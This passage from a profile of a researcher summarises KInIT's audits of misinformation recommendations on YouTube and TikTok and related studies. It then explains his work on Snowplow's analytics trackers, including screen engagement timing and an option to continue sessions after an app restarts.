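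Such audits would need software to label the videos, and in the 2022 version the group calls for people to supervise it. They should be able to monitor its accuracy, see explanations of its decisions and overrule it. These are the group's joint positions, and the papers do not show which came from Tomlein.

Later work at KInIT supports the case for repeating audits. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of TikTok. Pecher and Srba were co-authors, but Tomlein was not. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most. When the KInIT team ran its bots in early 2025, more than three years after one of those studies, the time spent watching a video had more influence. The choice of measure alone could produce completely different findings. The work took about nine person-months,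 partly because earlier code was missing or out of date, and TikTok banned some of the bots. The researchers conclude that the findings of one-off audits often hold only for a short time.

That result is about TikTok, but it is a good reason not to assume that the YouTube figures from March 2021 still hold. KInIT has continued one part of the YouTube study, checking every week whether the labelled videos are still online. A year after the experiment, 14% of the videos promoting misinformation were offline. After three years, about 21% of them were offline, compared with about 6% of the debunking and neutral videos, according to KInIT's *Does YouTube fight misinformation videos?* (2025).

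About 60% of the missing promoting videos had disappeared for reasons that KInIT attributes to YouTube, such as a removed account or a breach of its guidelines. KInIT concludes that YouTube fights misinformation, but slowly. Of the promoting videos that the researchers had picked to feed to the bots, 32% were gone, compared with only 10% of those that the bots had come across on YouTube. Among the debunking videos that the bots had come across, 5% were gone. YouTube can also stop recommending a video without deleting it, so removals are a poor measure of whether the bubbles have weakened.

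Vaccine videos, which accounted for about half of the removals in the first year, remain a problem. Mejova and Tizzani (2025), in *Vaccine Hesitancy on YouTube*, collected 3,496 English-language videos that mentioned vaccination between November 2024 and February 2025. A language model classed about 21% of them as opposed to vaccination. Only 2.7% had been taken down by the time of the analysis, though the paper applies this figure to all the videos in one place and only to the opposed ones in another. The study did not measure what YouTube recommends.

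A newer audit, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026), does look at recommendations, but tests a different cause, which is reading news elsewhere on the web. Google collects data from many other sites, so this reading could affect what YouTube recommends. The study used 100 bots that were not logged in to any account. The bots watched one sports video, and then all except a control group read 20 news articles a day for five days. Some groups read political news, and one read misinformation.

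In an ordinary Chrome browser, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.013 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They did not in a browser that blocks tracking. These results are preliminary. A video that debunks a false claim also resembles it, a problem the Monant team had dealt with in its dataset. The small rise could come from more misinformation, more debunking or both.

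## Software engineering at Snowplow

Tomlein now works on a different kind of tracking software. A company can use Snowplow's software to record what people do in its own apps and websites, and to store the results in a database it controls. Snowplow calls its product "customer data infrastructure". In January 2024, Snowplow put new versions of its core software under a more restrictive licence, and it asks companies that want to use them to arrange a plan.

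Tomlein works mainly on the trackers, the code libraries that developers add to an app or website to record what its users do.

### From a tap to a database row

Suppose a shopper taps "Add to cart" in a shop's app. A line of code written by the shop's developers reports the tap to the tracker as an event with the category "cart" and the action "add". The tracker adds more information, such as which screen is open and which session the tap belongs to.

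The tracker can attach the wrong screen to an event. Snowplow's *Track screen views and engagement with the native mobile trackers* explains that the tracker adds the screen that is open when the event reaches it. If the app first waits for a reply from the shop's server, the shopper may already have moved to another screen. Recent versions have a setting that lets developers attach the original screen instead.

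The tracker then passes the event to its emitter, which sends the data, as described in Snowplow's *C++ tracker SDK*. On a phone, events wait in a small local database until the emitter can send them. By default, the emitter needs only one event before sending, but developers can have it collect 10 or 25 first, according to Snowplow's announcement of version 6.0.0. From that version on, the tracker can also delete old events if the phone stays offline for a long time.

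The emitter sends the event to a collector, a server that receives data from all the shop's users. If the collector returns an error, the tracker normally tries again. But for five error codes, including the one for a malformed request, it drops the events, according to Snowplow's *Mobile Trackers version 3.2.0 released*. Developers can change these codes.

After the collector receives the event, a program called Enrich checks it and can add information to it. A loader then writes the event to the shop's data warehouse, a database built for analysis, where the tap becomes a row that the shop's analysts can query. Snowplow's release notes list loaders for BigQuery, Snowflake and Databricks, among others. Snowplow also supplies data models, ready-made programs that combine such rows into tables of views, sessions and users.

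### From KInIT to Snowplow

Tomlein was working on Snowplow's software before he left KInIT in April 2022. His earliest dated work for Snowplow is an article of 1 February 2022, *Snowplow tracker for Flutter apps*, which announces the first release of a new tracker. He had almost certainly started by January, because he opened that project's first issue (an entry in its list of tasks and bugs), according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / snowplow-incubator/snowplow-flutter-tracker issues and pull requests*, and two trial versions came before the release.

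His articles and release notices for Snowplow don't include his job title or the date he joined. The data scientist job mentioned in his KInIT profile may have been elsewhere, since the profile first appeared in February 2021, a year before the Flutter article.

His GitHub profile, which features Snowplow's iOS tracker, also lists KInIT's organisation on the site and so connects the two careers.

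The latest release notice under his name is from 19 February 2026. Exceeds AI, a site that automatically summarises programmers' public code, has an entry for him for March 2026. There is no public sign that he has changed jobs since. Snowplow had moved its release notes to its documentation site by August (Snowplow, *Release notes have moved to the Docs portal*, 2026), and the notes there do not name an author, so the lack of later notices under his name is not evidence that he left.

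### The trackers he works on

Flutter is a framework for building an app for several kinds of device from the same code. Tomlein's Flutter tracker passes events to Snowplow's existing trackers for iOS, Android and the web, so a developer can write the tracking code once. Snowplow records screen views on mobile and page views on the web, and Tomlein describes a setting that lets developers choose which to record in the web version of an app. Recording screen views everywhere suits most apps that run on several platforms, while recording page views on the web suits apps built mainly for browsers.

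He was the Flutter tracker's most active contributor for its first few years. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / snowplow / snowplow-flutter-tracker issue stats*, with figures stored in early 2025, credits him with 37 of its 52 issues and 32 of its 56 pull requests (proposed code changes). Another developer opened 18 of the other pull requests. A pull request can be one line or a whole feature, so these counts only roughly indicate who wrote the tracker.

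In 2025 and 2026 he announced releases of five trackers on Snowplow's support site:

| Date | Tracker | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | iOS and Android 6.2.0 | Option to continue a session after the app restarts |
| 4 April 2025 | iOS 6.2.1 | Fix for a crash when a media player reports an impossible playback position |
| 4 April 2025 | JavaScript 4.5.0 | Fix for an error that appeared under certain conditions |
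| 11 April 2025 | PHP 0.9.1 | Support for server-side anonymisation |
| 30 May 2025 | Flutter 0.8.0 | Tracking of events inside WebViews |
| 19 February 2026 | Android 6.3.1 | Two bug fixes |

Hybrid apps combine ordinary screens with WebViews, which are web pages embedded in an app. Snowplow's *Track events from hybrid apps with the native mobile trackers* explains that the tracking has to cover both.

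Most of these are small maintenance releases, and Tomlein did not necessarily write the code in the releases he announced. He also answers users on the support site. In one reply, he confirmed a bug a user had reported and opened a ticket for it.

Exceeds AI's summaries suggest he has done much of his recent programming on the JavaScript tracker. In July 2024 he added a way to filter out unwanted events before the tracker records them, and in August he replaced its method of sending data. That winter he worked on tracking for React Native, another framework for phone apps. The summaries are machine-generated and tend to be positive about every change, so they are a better guide to what he worked on than to how much it mattered.

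### Measuring screen engagement

In February 2024 Tomlein announced a larger feature, screen engagement tracking, in *Introducing Mobile Screen Engagement Tracking Feature in Snowplow Trackers Version 6*. It measures how long a user spends on each screen of an app and how much of the screen's content they view. It works on iOS and Android and in apps built with React Native or Flutter. The article has Tomlein's byline but does not name the programmers who built the feature.

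The tracker does the measuring on the phone, in these steps:

1. When a screen opens, the tracker records a screen view event and starts timing. In some apps it detects new screens automatically, while in others the developers have to mark them.
2. If the user switches to another app, the tracker records an event for the move to the background. It then counts background time until the user returns, when it records another event and goes back to counting foreground time.
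3. As the user scrolls, the app reports what has come into view. For a list, it reports the position of each item viewed and the total number of items. For other content, it reports the scroll position and the size of the content in pixels, and the tracker keeps the smallest and largest positions in each direction.
4. Just before the next screen view, the tracker records a "screen end" event, which closes the timing for the old screen.

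The tracker combines the scrolling reports with the two times in a "screen summary" instead of sending each report separately. It attaches the summary to the screen end event and to the events that record the app moving to the background and back. It records the times automatically, but developers have to add some code to measure scrolling.

For example, a shopper opens a list of 40 products and looks at it for 45 seconds. They answer a message in another app for 20 seconds, come back for another 30 seconds, and then open one of the products. The tracker would send these summaries:

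| Time | What the shopper does | Foreground | Background | Last item viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 s | Switches to another app | 45 s | 0 s | 12 |
| 65 s | Returns to the list | 45 s | 20 s | 12 |
| 95 s | Opens a product | 75 s | 20 s | 18 |

The summaries are running totals, so an analyst should use the last one. Adding up the foreground column would give 165 seconds, more than the whole visit. Snowplow's data model reports the foreground time as an "engaged time" of 75 seconds and the sum of the foreground and background times as an "absolute time" of 95 seconds. The shopper reached item 18 of 40, or 45% of the list.

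Snowplow's web tracker instead measures time by sending a small event, called a page ping, every few seconds while the page is open. With the settings in Tomlein's Flutter article, the first ping comes after 15 seconds and the rest every 10 seconds, so 75 seconds of reading would produce about seven pings. Tomlein writes that the mobile method means less data to send and process. A likely drawback is that an app crash could lose all the time since the last summary, whereas a web page would lose only the few seconds since the last ping.

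The results also depend on the tracker correctly recognising when a screen begins and ends. In the first Android version, the screen end event carried the name of the next screen, so an analyst could have credited the time to the wrong one. A user reported this in the Snowplow forum thread *New screen_end event*, and the company fixed it in version 6.0.1. A later Android bug, fixed in January 2025, recorded a new screen view whenever someone returned to the app, which would split one visit into two.

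Hybrid apps have a similar problem. When a WebView opens on top of an ordinary screen, the tracker keeps adding time to the screen underneath, which the user can no longer see. Snowplow advises developers to end the screen themselves in that case.

Even when all of this works, "engaged time" only measures how long the screen was open in the foreground, and the user may have been looking elsewhere. In the fake news study that Tomlein worked on in 2019, the researchers needed an eye tracker to find out what people looked at.

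### Continuing a session after a restart

A session is a period of activity by one user, and companies commonly count sessions to see how often people use an app. According to Snowplow's *Track sessions with the native mobile trackers*, the trackers start a new session when the gap between events is longer than a limit, which is 30 minutes by default. Developers can set separate limits for when the app is in the foreground and in the background. With a background limit of 15 seconds, for example, a user who returns after 27 seconds starts a new session.

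Despite this rule, the tracker used to start a new session whenever the app restarted, even if the last event was only a minute old. Phones often close apps in the background to free memory, so a user could start a new session without having meant to leave the app.

In November 2019, a GitHub user opened *Add setting to avoid session reset at app restart*, a request labelled "priority:low". More than five years later, Tomlein (2025) announced such an option in *Snowplow iOS and Android trackers 6.2.0*.

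In this case he also wrote code for the feature he announced. His change to the Android tracker, *Add an option to continue previously persisted session when the app restarts* (2025), is dated 10 February, four days before the release. It does not include the iOS version, so it does not show who wrote that.

The old Android code kept the time of the last session check only in working memory, which is lost when an app closes. After a restart, the tracker could not calculate how long the user had been away. With Tomlein's option switched on, the tracker saves the session to permanent storage after every event, including the number of events so far and the time of the last one. When the app restarts, the tracker continues the old session if the time since the last event is within the limit.

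Tomlein added three tests for this. In the first, the option is off and a restart begins a new session. In the second, it is on, and the first event after the restart becomes the third event of the old session. In the third, the option is on, but the test waits half a second, longer than the limit of a tenth of a second, so a new session begins.

The option can change a company's statistics a good deal. Suppose a shopper uses an app from 10:00 to 10:10 and the phone then closes it. The shopper opens it again at 10:20, buys something and leaves at 10:30:

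| | Sessions | Average length | Sessions with a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option off | 2 | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Option on | 1 | 30 minutes | 100% |

If the shopper had come back at 11:00, the gap would have exceeded 30 minutes and there would have been two sessions with or without the option. A company that switches the option on may see fewer, longer sessions even if people use its app as before, so the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones.

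The option is off by default, so installing version 6.2.0 does not change the counts by itself. Turning it on makes the phone do slightly more work, because the tracker writes to storage after every event instead of only when a new session starts.
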